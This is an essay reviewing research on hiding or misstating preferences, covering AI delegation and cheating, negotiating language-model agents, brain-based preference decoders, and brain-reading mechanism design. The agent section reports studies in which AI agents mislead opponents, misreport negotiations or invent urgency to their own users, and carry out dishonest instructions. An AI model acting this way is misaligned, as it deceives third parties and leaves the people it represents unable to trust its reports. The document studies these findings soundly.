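Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of temptation in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using tasks where people could earn more by cheating. In one, a version of the die-rolling task, participants had a machine report for them. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), in some conditions people gave the machine biased or unbiased examples to learn from, and in others they set it a general goal, such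 as putting profit or honesty first.

People requested more cheating when they could bring it about in these ways, without telling the machine exactly what to do, whether they chose to delegate or had to. When delegation was compulsory, the increase could not have come from dishonest people being keener to use the machine, which suggests that the way people give instructions changes what they are willing to ask for.

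Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for large language models. One participant told the model to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Someone who dislikes lying may still write this, because she hasn't lied or asked for a lie. If the model then inflates the number, she can believe she left the decision to it.

People giving written instructions didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The larger difference was that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat on the task reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Someone who wants a human assistant to lie has to find one who is willing, which gives the other side some protection. Delegating to a machine weakens that protection.

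The participants were real people with money at stake, so the study is better evidence about human behaviour than a simulation would be. But participants know what number they rolled on a die, while preferences are often vague. People can more easily persuade themselves that they don't really want a film than that they rolled a five when they rolled a two. They might therefore be even more comfortable with an agent that slightly misstates their preferences, though the study didn't test this.

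### How agents report what people want

An agent may also misstate a preference without any hint from its user. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight language models, over matters such as the price of a used car or the length of a contract. In some runs, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, it could consult the user, played by another language model, throughout.

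An agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 2.92% of the runs without a user and 17.35% of those with one. One user explained that a figure was something to aim for and that she could accept less, and asked the agent not to make her limits any tighter, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. A person who gave those instructions would have been honest about her preference and asked her agent to be honest too, but the other side would still have heard something false.

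It isn't clear how much of the increase came from the user's presence itself. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, against 2.9 for agents without one, so they had more chances to overstate a demand. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase in other kinds of misconduct towards the opposing side, such as false claims about earlier offers, but the researchers don't report the same calculation for overstated demands. Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but overstating demands was only weakly related to earnings (a median correlation of 0.08).

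The agents also misled the users they represented. In about 13% of the runs with a user, they misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. One told its user that the seller refused to lower the price, although the seller had not said so. The rate of misconduct towards users, including false claims of urgency, ranged from 1.6% for one model to 50% for another. A user misled this way might accept a price she would otherwise have rejected, so even her own final decision would be poor evidence of what she wanted.

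Agents can mislead the other side without stating anything false. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over cheap groceries, with a price limit for each side. Another model scored how honest they were about their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against their own interest. Williamson's self-interested but candid house seller would score about 3. Outright lies were rare, but when an agent was told both limits and its opponent only one, the agent's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

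Misleading the opponent didn't help in these games either. The agent that knew less took between 58% and 70% of the available gain, the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. The researchers think the better-informed agents conceded to ambitious opening offers. Training made the agents better at bargaining but less honest. When the researchers trained a smaller model only to increase its own profit, its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by as much as 0.72 as a seller. One trained seller drove the average price above the buyer's limit, so on average the buyer lost money by making a deal.

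Nobody rewarded that model for deceiving. A company could therefore produce a deceptive agent just by training it to get customers better deals, and customers could encourage this by choosing whichever agent saved them the most. Nora might choose an agent because it saves her money, tell it truthfully that she wants the film but would like to pay less, and never see the message in which it claims she has lost interest.

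Other agents instead reveal too much. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models that bargained for a simulated person over things like refunds and rent deposits. Depending on the model, they revealed the person's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. A simple scripted agent that kept the limit secret secured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero, because the opponent offered exactly that amount and never improved on it. Real opponents may exploit such disclosures less, because Liu deliberately made this one better at it than current language models are.

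An agent's faults may depend on its model, its training and its opponent, and the person it acts for may not notice them. Liu cites trials by Anthropic in which agents traded on behalf of employees. Better models got better prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference. If people can't tell when an agent bargains badly, they may also not notice when it is dishonest.

None of these 2026 experiments measures how often agents misstate the preferences of real people. Pan and Liu simulated the people their agents represented, and the agents in the grocery games represented nobody. We also don't know whether people would correct an agent's false statement if they saw it, or accept it because it saved them money. Bargaining gives an agent an obvious reason to mislead. An agent that chose music for its owner would have less reason to, and might even describe her tastes more accurately than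 a recommender could infer them from her clicks.

Agents could also make group campaigns easier to run. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) warns that better coordination between agents could make manipulative groups more effective and agreements between agents harder for people to oversee. Much of the work in the playlist campaign was counting songs and choosing positions, which software can do more easily than fans. A fan who simply told her agent to support her favourite band might end up in such a campaign without knowing it existed.

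## Can a person hide or fake a preference when a device reads the brain?

Nora controls what she tells an agent and which buttons she presses, but she may have less control over how her brain responds to a song in the first second. A brain reader is a recording device with software that infers a mental state, such as a preference, from the recording. If a service could use one to find out what she likes, the false thumbs-up, the private session and the skipped trailer might all stop working.

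### What the devices record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity many times a second, mostly from its outer layer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain while the person lies still in a large, noisy scanner. These changes lag a few seconds behind nerve cell activity. Implanted electrodes require surgery, but they record from inside the skull and measure activity precisely in both space and time, as *Brain-to-text* explains.

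Software has to infer preferences from the data these devices record. It learns which patterns go with liking something, usually from recordings paired with what the person said or did. In much of the EEG work, researchers look for the P300, a rise in voltage between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after an event. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), a review of memory detection written for lawyers, describes the P300 as a response to things that are "rare, recognized, and meaningful".

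They also point out that in a brain-based memory test, the examiner has to pick an item, show it and look for a response. The test can't simply read out whatever a person remembers. This is a serious limit for a detective, who may not know what to show, but it hardly matters for a music service, which always has a record of the song it is playing.

### Recommendations from brain responses

Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, recorded EEG from 31 people in Helsinki as they looked at 240 computer-generated faces, shown at two a second, and made a mental note of the ones they found attractive. The participants later clicked on those faces, and the researchers rated each face from 0 to 3 for each person, based on how often that person had picked it.

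About 350 to 500 milliseconds after a face appeared, the average voltage over the back of the head rose with the rating. The researchers trained software separately for each person to predict ratings from responses like this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.35 with a simple statistical method and 0.41 with a neural network, compared with 0.53 for random guesses. The statistical method was more accurate than guessing for 28 of the 31 people.

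They then used these predictions in place of likes for collaborative filtering. The best version had an error of 0.29 and beat guessing for everyone, including four people whose brain responses the neural network could not read on their own. Clicked ratings worked only a little better as input, so brain readings could almost replace them for this narrow task.

People still had to click on faces to train the software, so Nora could teach it the wrong pattern by clicking on faces she disliked. Davis and colleagues didn't test this. She couldn't do it if the software were trained on other people's recordings, and memory research suggests that such training can work. Murphy and Rissman report that fMRI memory decoders trained on some people also performed well on others.

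*Investigation of fNIRS Brain Sensing as Input to Information Filtering Systems* (Peck, Afergan and Jacob, 2013) tested an older system that recommended films in real time. It shone near-infrared light through the foreheads of 14 people to measure blood oxygen as they read about films. The system predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale for 27% of films, compared with 20% for random guesses, and came within one point for 72%. Across all 20 films, participants didn't rate its recommendations significantly higher than a fixed list of films with average ratings. They did from the 14th film on, with a median of 4 stars against 3, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers chose that starting point after seeing when the recommendations improved.

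### Did the brain contradict what people said?

In a second paper, *Contradicted by the Brain*, the Helsinki team (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022) looked for preferences that people had not reported, apparently using the same 31 recordings. They measured the decoder's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it gives a random liked face a higher score than a random disliked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For stated preferences, the average was about 0.7 (the paper gives both 0.70 and 0.66).

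The researchers then took only the faces that a participant had never picked. They tested whether the participant's brain responses differed between the third of these faces that were most popular with the whole group and the third that were least popular. They could run the test on 25 people, and the decoder did better than chance for 13 of them. The average AUC across all 25 was 0.60, which means the decoder scored a popular face above an unpopular one about six times in ten.

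Davis and colleagues conclude that brain responses can contradict what people say they like. A participant may have found a face attractive but not picked it because of social pressure, which would make it a hidden preference. But every face she never picked was rated 0, whether she nearly picked it or strongly disliked it. Popular faces were probably near misses more often. If her brain responded more strongly to near misses, the response added detail to her answer rather than contradicting it.

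The response may also have reflected something other than liking. Participants were searching for attractive faces, and the late signal over the back of the head grows when people attend to something relevant to their task. A face that looked like a possible match could have caught a participant's attention before she decided against it. Or she may have recognised that other people would find the face attractive. The researchers suggest this second explanation but say the cause needs further investigation.

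In the University of Copenhagen's *Computers can now predict our preferences directly from our brain*, Spapé explains that the signals come very soon after a person sees a face, so they have more to do with immediate impressions than with considered behaviour. Those impressions are real facts about a person, but a service that trusted them over her clicks might favour her wish to hear the distracting singer over her wish to get some work done.

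A follow-up study could separate these explanations by later offering people private choices. If they then picked the popular faces they had rejected in the laboratory, the brain reading would have revealed a preference they had not reported. If they rejected the faces again, the reading would more likely have reflected attention or knowledge of other people's tastes.

### Headsets, scanners and language decoders

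People can already buy EEG headsets, such as Muse and Emotiv. In *Privacy in the Age of Neurotechnology*, Kablo and Arias-Cabarcos (2023) found that games were the largest category in the app stores for these devices. Makers of virtual-reality headsets were also starting to add brain sensors. The 287 people surveyed for the paper were interested in using the technology for health, research and self-knowledge, but had strong concerns about its use in advertising.

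None of the preference studies here used a consumer headset. In the Helsinki laboratory, participants wore 32 electrodes and looked at near-identical grey-framed portraits. Songs and films change from moment to moment, so it is harder to tell which part prompted a response. In 2021, the Helsinki researchers guessed that casual users would have to wait at least ten years for the technology.

Decoding has advanced fastest for language. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on recordings from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total. The researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at French research institutions. Their software could decode some words absent from its training data, and it kept improving with more recordings. It did worse with EEG than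 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with laboratory equipment. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a system for turning EEG into text, recovers keywords from a fixed vocabulary and matches them to a limited pool of sentences. Its developers say this doesn't show that a computer can produce unrestricted text from EEG.

These limits protect people's thoughts better than their tastes. Reconstructing a sentence means choosing among a huge number of possibilities, but a recommender may only need to detect whether Nora enjoyed the song. In the Helsinki experiment, about 25 minutes of recording per person gave a usable answer to that sort of question.

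### Noise, false readings and real changes

Nora could try to mislead a brain reader by adding noise, which would make the reading uninformative. She could try to produce a specific false reading, such as one that looks like boredom. Or she could actually change how she responds to the item, in which case the reading would be correct.

Suppose the film shop uses a brain reader to sort its customers into fans and non-fans, and the reader is right 70% of the time. Nora is a fan who wants to pass as a non-fan. If she does nothing, the shop mistakes her for a non-fan 30% of the time. If she turns her reading into pure noise, that rises to 50%. If she could reverse the reading completely, it would rise to 70%.

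Noise helps her less if the software detects it. A shop that can't use her reading will go by what it knows about its other customers, and if most of them are fans, it will assume she is one too. Crude noise is also easy to detect. Davis and colleagues threw out about 12% of their recordings because of blinks and similar disturbances. If a participant had blinked constantly, they would have lost a lot of data, but their software would not have wrongly classified her as someone who found the faces dull.

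The simplest way for a person to hide a preference from a headset is to take the headset off. This works only if she doesn't need it for something else, such as playing a game, and if the service doesn't treat her refusal to wear it as a sign that she has something to hide.

### Hiding a memory

Most research on fooling devices that read the brain concerns memories, because police and courts would like to know whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. In one common test, the examiner mixes a few details that only a guilty person would recognise with irrelevant ones, and checks whether the crime details produce a larger P300, an electrical brain response.

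*Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests* describes two EEG experiments in which guilty participants tried not to remember a crime. When they were often reminded of the crime, trying not to remember it made the EEG response over the back of the head indistinguishable from the one they produced when innocent. Their responses to other items didn't change significantly, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

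Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, ran a similar test with fMRI. Twenty-four young men memorised 200 faces. The next day, they lay in a scanner and saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones. In the first half of the session, they reported truthfully whether they recognised each face. In the second half, the researchers asked them to fool the computer by giving the opposite answer and using simple mental strategies to make old faces seem new and new faces seem old.

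A decoder trained on truthful responses had an AUC of 0.67 on other truthful responses, but 0.51, no better than guessing, when participants were hiding their memories. Hiding also lowered its accuracy from 73% to 52% on the tenth of responses it was most confident about, so its confidence could not be used to tell which of its guesses were correct.

The participants also came close to producing a false reading. Uncapher and colleagues trained a decoder on brain activity from four to six seconds after a face appeared, then tested it on activity a few seconds later, when participants would have been using their strategies. The AUC was 0.43, significantly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the decoder tended to mistake old faces for new ones and new faces for old ones. It still ranked 43% of old-new pairs correctly, which means the participants had shifted the reading in the direction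 they wanted but did not control it.

A better test can defeat some of these strategies. *The effect of mental countermeasures* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an EEG test that gave participants feedback on how well they were concealing their knowledge. Training in mental countermeasures weakened their usual response to items they recognised, but not their response to the feedback. That response, which reflected how much they cared about getting caught, still identified concealed knowledge with an AUC of 0.86.

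*Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports no errors in 76 EEG tests. Only some of the tests involved a crime or a $100,000 reward for beating the test, and one of the authors was affiliated with the company Brainwave Science. Even taken at face value, the result doesn't prove that the test is infallible, because with a true error rate of 4%, about one in 20 series of 76 tests would contain no errors.

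### Learning to control a reading

People have also changed their brain activity deliberately when they weren't trying to beat a detector. In *Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation*, an fMRI decoder measured how strongly 33 people brought remembered scenes to mind. The evidence for a scene was clearly weaker when they tried to suppress it than when they tried to recall it. Suppression also weakened the memories themselves, so someone who repeatedly suppresses a memory to hide it may come to remember it less well.

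People may get better at hiding or faking a preference with neurofeedback, a form of training in which they see a display of their own brain activity and try to change it. *Inducing a mental context for associative memory formation with real-time fMRI neurofeedback* first trained a decoder to distinguish activity caused by pictures of faces from activity caused by pictures of houses. Participants then saw an abstract display of how face-like or house-like their activity was and practised shifting it, so they were learning to change a decoder's output, as someone faking a preference would have to. But thinking of a house is an ordinary mental act, and it isn't clear that someone could learn in the same way to look bored to a decoder while hearing a song she loves.

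A consumer headset might make such practice easier. If it shows its owner a score for how much she likes each song, she can try different thoughts and keep the ones that change the score. The participants in Uncapher's experiment lowered the decoder's accuracy to chance without such a display.

### Changing how much a thing appeals

For preferences, the best evidence of control comes from experiments in which people changed what they thought about. In an fMRI study by Hare, Malmaud and Rangel (2011), participants chose between foods, sometimes after a reminder to consider how healthy the foods were. The reminder led to healthier choices and made activity in a brain region that tracks value depend more on how healthy a food was.

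Reinterpreting a picture can have a similar effect on emotion. Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues (2002) asked people to think about unpleasant photographs in less upsetting ways. The participants felt less upset and had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses.

These people weren't faking. Those who thought about health really did choose differently, and an accurate brain reader should have registered the change. But the change might be brief. If Nora thinks hard about a film's weak plot while the shop reads her brain, and her excitement returns as soon as she starts watching, the reading would have been accurate at the time but still misled the shop about how much she wanted the film.

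This also makes it hard to distinguish honest reflection from misleading the system. Someone who thinks about calories because she wants to eat better may have the same thoughts, and produce the same reading, as someone who does it so that a vending machine will record her as disliking chocolate. As with Nora's thumbs-up, only the purpose differs, and the brain reader can't detect that unless it also reads intentions.

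### Decoders that need cooperation

In May 2023, Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth published an fMRI decoder that reconstructs the gist of stories people hear or imagine. UT Austin's *Dr. Alex Huth and colleagues publish in Nature Neuroscience* describes it as a non-invasive decoder of continuous language. The decoder needs an MRI scanner, so it isn't portable. Kablo and Arias-Cabarcos mistakenly describe it as an EEG system, which would be portable.

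Tang and colleagues tested whether the decoder would work on somewho resisted, and found that it needed the person's cooperation during both training and use. Each participant had to spend many hours in the scanner listening to stories before the decoder could read their brain activity, and decoders trained on other people performed barely above chance. Even after training, the decoder did much worse when participants silently did certain other mental tasks while a story was playing. These tasks in effect added noise, but they didn't make the decoder report a different story that the participants had chosen.

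Long training has since become less necessary. Tang and Huth (2025) trained decoders on other people, then adapted them to a new person using about an hour of recordings, which they could make while the person watched silent films. Someone might agree to watch films in a scanner without realising that she was helping to train a language decoder, though she could still resist when someone used it on her.

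Implants raise a different concern, because a person who relies on one to speak can't easily switch it off. Kunz and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech impairments who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Their system could decode sentences that the participants only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got about 74% of the words right in the best case. It could also pick up some inner speech that the participants hadn't been told to produce, such as silent counting.

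The researchers tried two safeguards. One trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, so that it responded only when a participant tried to speak. The other kept the decoder locked until a participant thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Both safeguards are in the software, so the user has to trust whoever runs it. The electrodes record the same activity with or without them, and a company that kept the recordings could later apply a decoder that lacks the safeguards.

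### What nobody has tried to fake

People have weakened both EEG and fMRI readings. For memories, they have also slightly reversed an fMRI reading. The food and picture experiments changed the response itself, but they didn't test whether anyone could deceive a decoder. The implant study was about safeguards built into the device, so it doesn't show how well users could have resisted on their own.

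None of these studies asked people to hide or fake a preference while researchers tried to decode it. The Helsinki team could have asked participants to respond to attractive faces as if they were plain, then tested the decoder trained on their honest responses on those new ones. This experiment would need few new resources, because the researchers already had the faces, equipment and software.

Preferences could be easier to fake than memories, because how much a person likes a face depends partly on which features she thinks about, while whether she has seen it before does not. Preferences could also be harder to fake, because the Helsinki signal appeared less than half a second after each face, and the fMRI participants needed several seconds to mask what they had recognised.

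### Will better decoders close these routes?

A person has to notice what she wants to hide before she can hide it, and a good enough instrument might detect that moment. Uncapher's decoder picked up a faint signal of it four to six seconds after a face appeared, with an AUC of 0.55 even when participants were concealing their memories. The AUC was higher for those who remembered the faces best. fMRI is slow, so a faster method might separate the first reaction from the attempt to cover it up.

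Concealment also produces its own pattern of brain activity. Uncapher and colleagues trained a new decoder on responses from the part of the session in which people were hiding their memories, and it distinguished old faces from new ones even better than the original decoder had with truthful responses. Although participants had made their brain activity misleading, it still contained the information they were trying to hide.

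A service that records someone every day can also combine many weak readings. Suppose each reading tells it whether Nora likes punk, and it goes with the majority of 101 readings. If the errors are independent of each other, the results are:

| Nora's behaviour | Chance that one reading is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Responds naturally | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| Hides her taste imperfectly | 55% | 84% |
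| Produces pure noise | 50% | 50% |
| Tilts the reading slightly | 45% | 16% |

If Nora hides a taste imperfectly, she can keep it from the service for an evening but not for a year, because the service can combine many readings. She would also have to keep hiding it, and people who skip settings pages are unlikely to monitor their thoughts through every song. But if she could maintain even a slight bias in her responses, it would mislead the service more over time, because the readings would add evidence for the wrong answer. Combining readings also won't correct an error that affects all of them. If the signal measures attention, a thousand readings will give an excellent estimate of what catches Nora's attention but may still be wrong about what she likes.

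People can't resist a test they don't notice. Kablo and Arias-Cabarcos cite experiments in which researchers chose the images that headset users saw, some too brief to notice, and used their EEG responses to extract private information such as PINs or the area where they lived. A streaming service could do something similar without hidden images. A viewer's responses to scenes in a film she thought was harmless could reveal a taste she keeps private.

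Better decoders may not be enough. The decoder trained on concealment worked because the researchers knew which faces each participant had seen. A shop doesn't know which of its customers are hiding a preference, so it has no correct answers to train a decoder on. It could pay volunteers to fake indifference in a laboratory, but its customers might use other strategies, and change them once the software learned to detect them.

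Murphy and Rissman distinguish technological limits, which better equipment can overcome, from biological ones, which it can't. In an earlier experiment they describe, an fMRI decoder was right 83% of the time about faces that people had correctly recognised or correctly judged to be new. When people made mistakes, its accuracy at telling whether they had seen the face was close to chance. The decoder was detecting the feeling of recognition, and a false memory can feel much like a true one. Similarly, a preference decoder may at best measure how much something appeals to a person now, and better equipment would make that same measurement more precise.

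Better devices therefore seem more likely to expose a person who hides a preference with noise or false readings than one who actually changes it. If Nora can make herself care less about the film while the shop is reading her brain, a better device will only detect more reliably that she doesn't want it.

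## Could brain readings make honest reporting the best policy?

Fining Nora whenever her answer disagreed with a brain reading might make her say what she wants, even if the readings were right six times in ten and so were a poor guide to her preferences on their own. Researchers at Caltech tried this on a problem that gives people a strong reason to understate their preferences.

### Who pays for the projector?

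The free-rider problem is that people sharing the cost of something understate how much they want it. It is common with public goods, such as national defence or a security guard for a block of flats, which people can enjoy whether or not they help to pay.

Suppose Nora and Omar are thinking of buying a projector for their flat. It costs 8 and is worth 9 to each of them. They agree to buy it if the values they state add up to more than 8, and to split the cost in proportion to those values. If both are honest, each pays 4. If Nora says it is worth only 1 to her, they still buy it, but she pays 0.8 and Omar pays 7.2. If both say 1, they don't buy the projector, even though it is worth 18 to them combined.

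Economists would like a rule for such decisions to have four properties:

- Efficiency: the group buys the good exactly when it is worth more to the members than it costs.
- Incentive compatibility: honesty is always each member's best strategy.
- A balanced budget: the members' payments exactly cover the cost.
- Voluntary participation: nobody who reports honestly expects to lose by taking part.

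In general, no rule that relies on reports alone can have all four. Suppose the projector costs 8 and each flatmate might value it at either 9 or 1. When Nora values it at 9 and Omar at 1, an efficient rule has them buy it, and it can charge Omar at most 1, or he would not take part. Now suppose both value it at 9. Omar could pretend to value it at 1 and pay at most 1, so honesty is his best strategy only if the rule also charges him at most 1 when he tells the truth. The same is true of Nora, so together they pay at most 2, which does not cover the cost.

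*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009) points out that this result assumes the group knows only what its members choose to report. Even an unreliable brain reading gives the group something to check the reports against.

### Fining people who disagree with the reader

Suppose understating her value saves Nora an amount s, and she pays a fine F if her report and the reading disagree. The reader is right with probability p. If she lies, the reading contradicts her whenever it is right, so she expects to pay pF. If she is honest, it contradicts her whenever it is wrong, so she expects to pay (1 − p)F. Honesty is her best strategy if the difference is more than she saves by lying:

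(2p − 1)F > s.

With s = 4, the fine has to exceed the amounts in this table. The last column shows how much a fine of that size costs someone who always tells the truth, on average.

| Chance the reader is right | Fine must exceed | Average cost to an honest person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5 |

Honest people won't take part willingly if they expect to lose 8, so the group has to refund the money. The refund must not depend on Nora's own report, or it would change her incentive to be honest. If everyone gets back 8, an honest person breaks even on average, but each time the 60% reader is used, she either gains 8 or loses 12.

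The calculation changes if Nora can influence the reading, as people have done in memory experiments. Let q be the chance that the reading contradicts her when she lies and tries to hide it. The condition becomes

(p + q − 1)F > s.

If she turns her reading into noise, q is 0.5, and with the 60% reader the fine has to exceed 40 instead of 20. If she can get q down to 0.4, the reading contradicts her no more often when she lies than when she tells the truth, so no fine is large enough to deter lying. Noise is much less of a problem with a 90% reader, because a fine of just over 10 is enough.

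### Ten people in a scanner

Krajbich and colleagues first ran a calibration experiment to test how well they could read values. They scanned 14 people with fMRI as each saw how many dollars an abstract public good was worth to them in that round. Software classified the value as low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10), and was right 60% of the time. The participants didn't know that anyone was trying to predict their values.

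In the main experiment, ten people from Caltech each played 50 rounds in groups of 5 to 25. The researchers scanned them one at a time and formed the groups afterwards from their recorded choices. The good cost $5 per member. In each round, participants saw how much the good was worth to them and reported that value as high or low. The group bought the good if more than half its members reported high.

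Krajbich (2011), whose doctoral thesis gives the full instructions, lists what each person paid when the group bought the good:

| Report | Reader says high | Reader says low |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

The members then shared any surplus or shortfall equally, which balanced the budget. With a reader that is 60% accurate, a false report costs $10 on average. An honest report costs an average of $7 for someone with a high value and $0 for someone with a low value.

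People reported their values truthfully about 98% of the time, with a rate of 99.5% for high values and 96.5% for low ones. The groups achieved 93% of the surplus (benefits minus costs) that would have been possible if everyone's value had been known. The best possible rule without brain readings would have achieved 23%.

The researchers calculated how well that other rule would do, rather than having people play under it. They required that telling the truth be the best strategy, that the budget balance and that nobody could lose by taking part. To meet these conditions, most worthwhile purchases have to be rejected. In a group of 25 where 20 people value the good highly, the good is worth about $185 and costs $125, but the group would buy it only 2% of the time.

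The comparison also slightly favours the scanner. The rule without readings ensures that no honest person loses in any round, while the rule with readings ensures only that honest people don't lose on average. Someone who truthfully reports a low value and gets a wrong reading owes $30 for something worth about $1 to her, before the group shares out the surplus. Participants were partly protected from this because the researchers paid them according to their average over 50 rounds. A residents' association voting once on a swimming pool couldn't protect its members this way.

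### They trusted the reader more than it deserved

In the main experiment, the software was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This wasn't significantly below the 60% that the researchers had told people to expect. But it is only one and a half standard errors above 50%, so the main experiment alone doesn't show that the software did better than guessing.

According to the paper, people with high values do best by telling the truth if the brain reader's accuracy is above 55%. The exact threshold from the payment table is 55.4%, and the reader's average accuracy was barely above it. Accuracy was probably below the threshold for some participants, because a standard error of 4 points among ten people implies a standard deviation of about 13 points in individual accuracy.

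Participants' behaviour depended on how accurate they thought the reader was. When asked afterwards to guess its accuracy on their own brains, with a bonus for a good guess, they said 64% on average. At that accuracy, honesty saves someone who values the good highly an average of $5.60 when the group buys it, compared with 40 cents at 56% accuracy.

A brain reader that does no better than chance would therefore work just as well as long as people believed in it, so whoever runs one has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. The participants couldn't find out how accurate the reader was, because they got no feedback until the experiment was over. People who used such a system regularly would see how often it contradicted their honest answers.

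Lower accuracy also undermines voluntary participation. The brain reader must be correct about 60% or 61% of the time, depending on group size, to ensure that people with low values don't lose on average. At 56%, some of them could expect to lose, and they couldn't sit out a round.

We can't be sure that the payments made people honest. The researchers explained in detail that telling the truth would earn the most, and quizzed everyone on the rules twice. This was reasonable, since a confused participant might lie by mistake. But no comparison group played the same game without readings, and some people may have told the truth because they dislike lying or because the instructions recommended it.

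### Does it pay to help the reader?

A system like this fails if people can interfere with the readings. Krajbich and colleagues say it has a safeguard, because honest people earn more when the readings are more accurate. In Caltech's 2009 announcement of the study, Krajbich says that participants who cooperate give a more accurate signal and so are less likely to pay an inappropriate tax.

This is right about someone who has already decided to tell the truth. With a high value and a 60% reader, she pays $7 on average, and she would pay $5.50 if she could make her brain activity consistent enough to raise the accuracy to 70%. But a person who is free to choose both her report and her thoughts has other options. Suppose Nora has a high value and the group will buy the good whatever she reports:

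| What Nora does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Reports high, responds naturally | $7 |
| Reports low, responds naturally | $10 |
| Reports low, makes her reading pure noise | $5 |
| Reports low, imitates a low-value response | $0 |

She does better to lie and confuse the reader than to tell the truth and help it.

Participants read in the instructions that adding noise would cost them money, but that calculation was for someone who added it in every round. Such a person would report low every time and pay $5 on average, compared with $3.50 for an honest person whose values are high half the time. Nora, however, would add noise only when her value was high.

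The experiment had some protection against this because the software learned from each person's own rounds, and the researchers knew that person's true value in every round. If Nora had imitated a low-value response whenever her value was high, the software couldn't have told her high values from her low ones, and it would also have contradicted half of her honest low reports. A council that trained its reader on honest volunteers beforehand wouldn't have this protection. The participants were free to try to control their brain activity, but the researchers had told them they wouldn't gain from it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they could have done it.

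Even an honest person's gain comes at other people's expense. If everyone is honest, the group makes the same decisions however accurate the brain reader is, and because the budget balances, accuracy only affects how the members divide the surplus. Suppose three people in a group of five value the good at $9 each and the other two value it at $1 each. The good costs $25 and is worth $29 to the group, so there is $4 to share.

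| Accuracy for all five | Average gain, high value | Average gain, low value |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | $1.76 | −$0.64 |
| 60% | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| 64% | $0.64 | $1.04 |
| 70% | −$0.20 | $2.30 |

If the brain reader became 70% accurate for everybody and the payments stayed the same, the people who wanted the good most would lose money by taking part. The designer would have to set new payments, which Krajbich's thesis shows how to do. With a more accurate reader, the payments can be much smaller, so honest people face less risk. That benefits everyone who dislikes gambling, but only if somebody updates the payments as the reader improves.

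### From two values to many

Krajbich's thesis extends the idea to any finite number of possible preferences, and to decisions other than buying public goods. It uses a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Suppose horror fans and other people tend to produce different brain readings. When Nora says she is a fan, she is in effect predicting what her reading will look like, so the designer can score her report as a forecast and pay her based on the score. The scoring gives her the best expected score if she tells the truth. The designer then scales up the payments until the expected loss from any lie is larger than the most she could gain from it. This can work even if the readings are only weakly informative, but the less informative they are, the larger the payments have to be.

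The designer also wants payments to average zero for honest people, so that they stay willing to take part, and to average a loss for anyone imitating them. This may be impossible if one group's readings look like a mixture of other groups' readings. Suppose a brain reader can output only "yes" or "no", and outputs "yes" for 70% of horror fans, 50% of people who are lukewarm about horror and 30% of people who hate it. For payments to lukewarm people to average zero, they must gain as much from one output as they lose from the other. If they gain from "yes", fans can profit by claiming to be lukewarm, and if they gain from "no", haters can. A reader with more detailed outputs might avoid this, for example if some readings were typical only of lukewarm people.

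The proof also requires a finite list of possible values. If Nora can name any amount, she can tell very small lies, and the readings of someone who values a film at 7 are almost the same as those of someone who values it at 6.99. Suppose understating her value by d saves her d but brings an expected penalty of kd². She gains d − kd², which is greatest when d = 1/(2k). With k = 1 she understates by 0.5, and with k = 10 by 0.05. Larger penalties make her lie smaller but never remove it, so with a continuous range of values the designer can get only approximate honesty.

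Two other assumptions are harder to meet. People must care only about their average earnings, not about risk, and they must be unable to manipulate the signal. The second assumption rules out most of what Nora might try.

### Tests without a scanner

The thesis reports two more experiments, which appear to be early versions of those in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design* (Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel, 2017). In both, a computer generated a signal from each person's assigned value with a set amount of error, so nobody could influence the signal.

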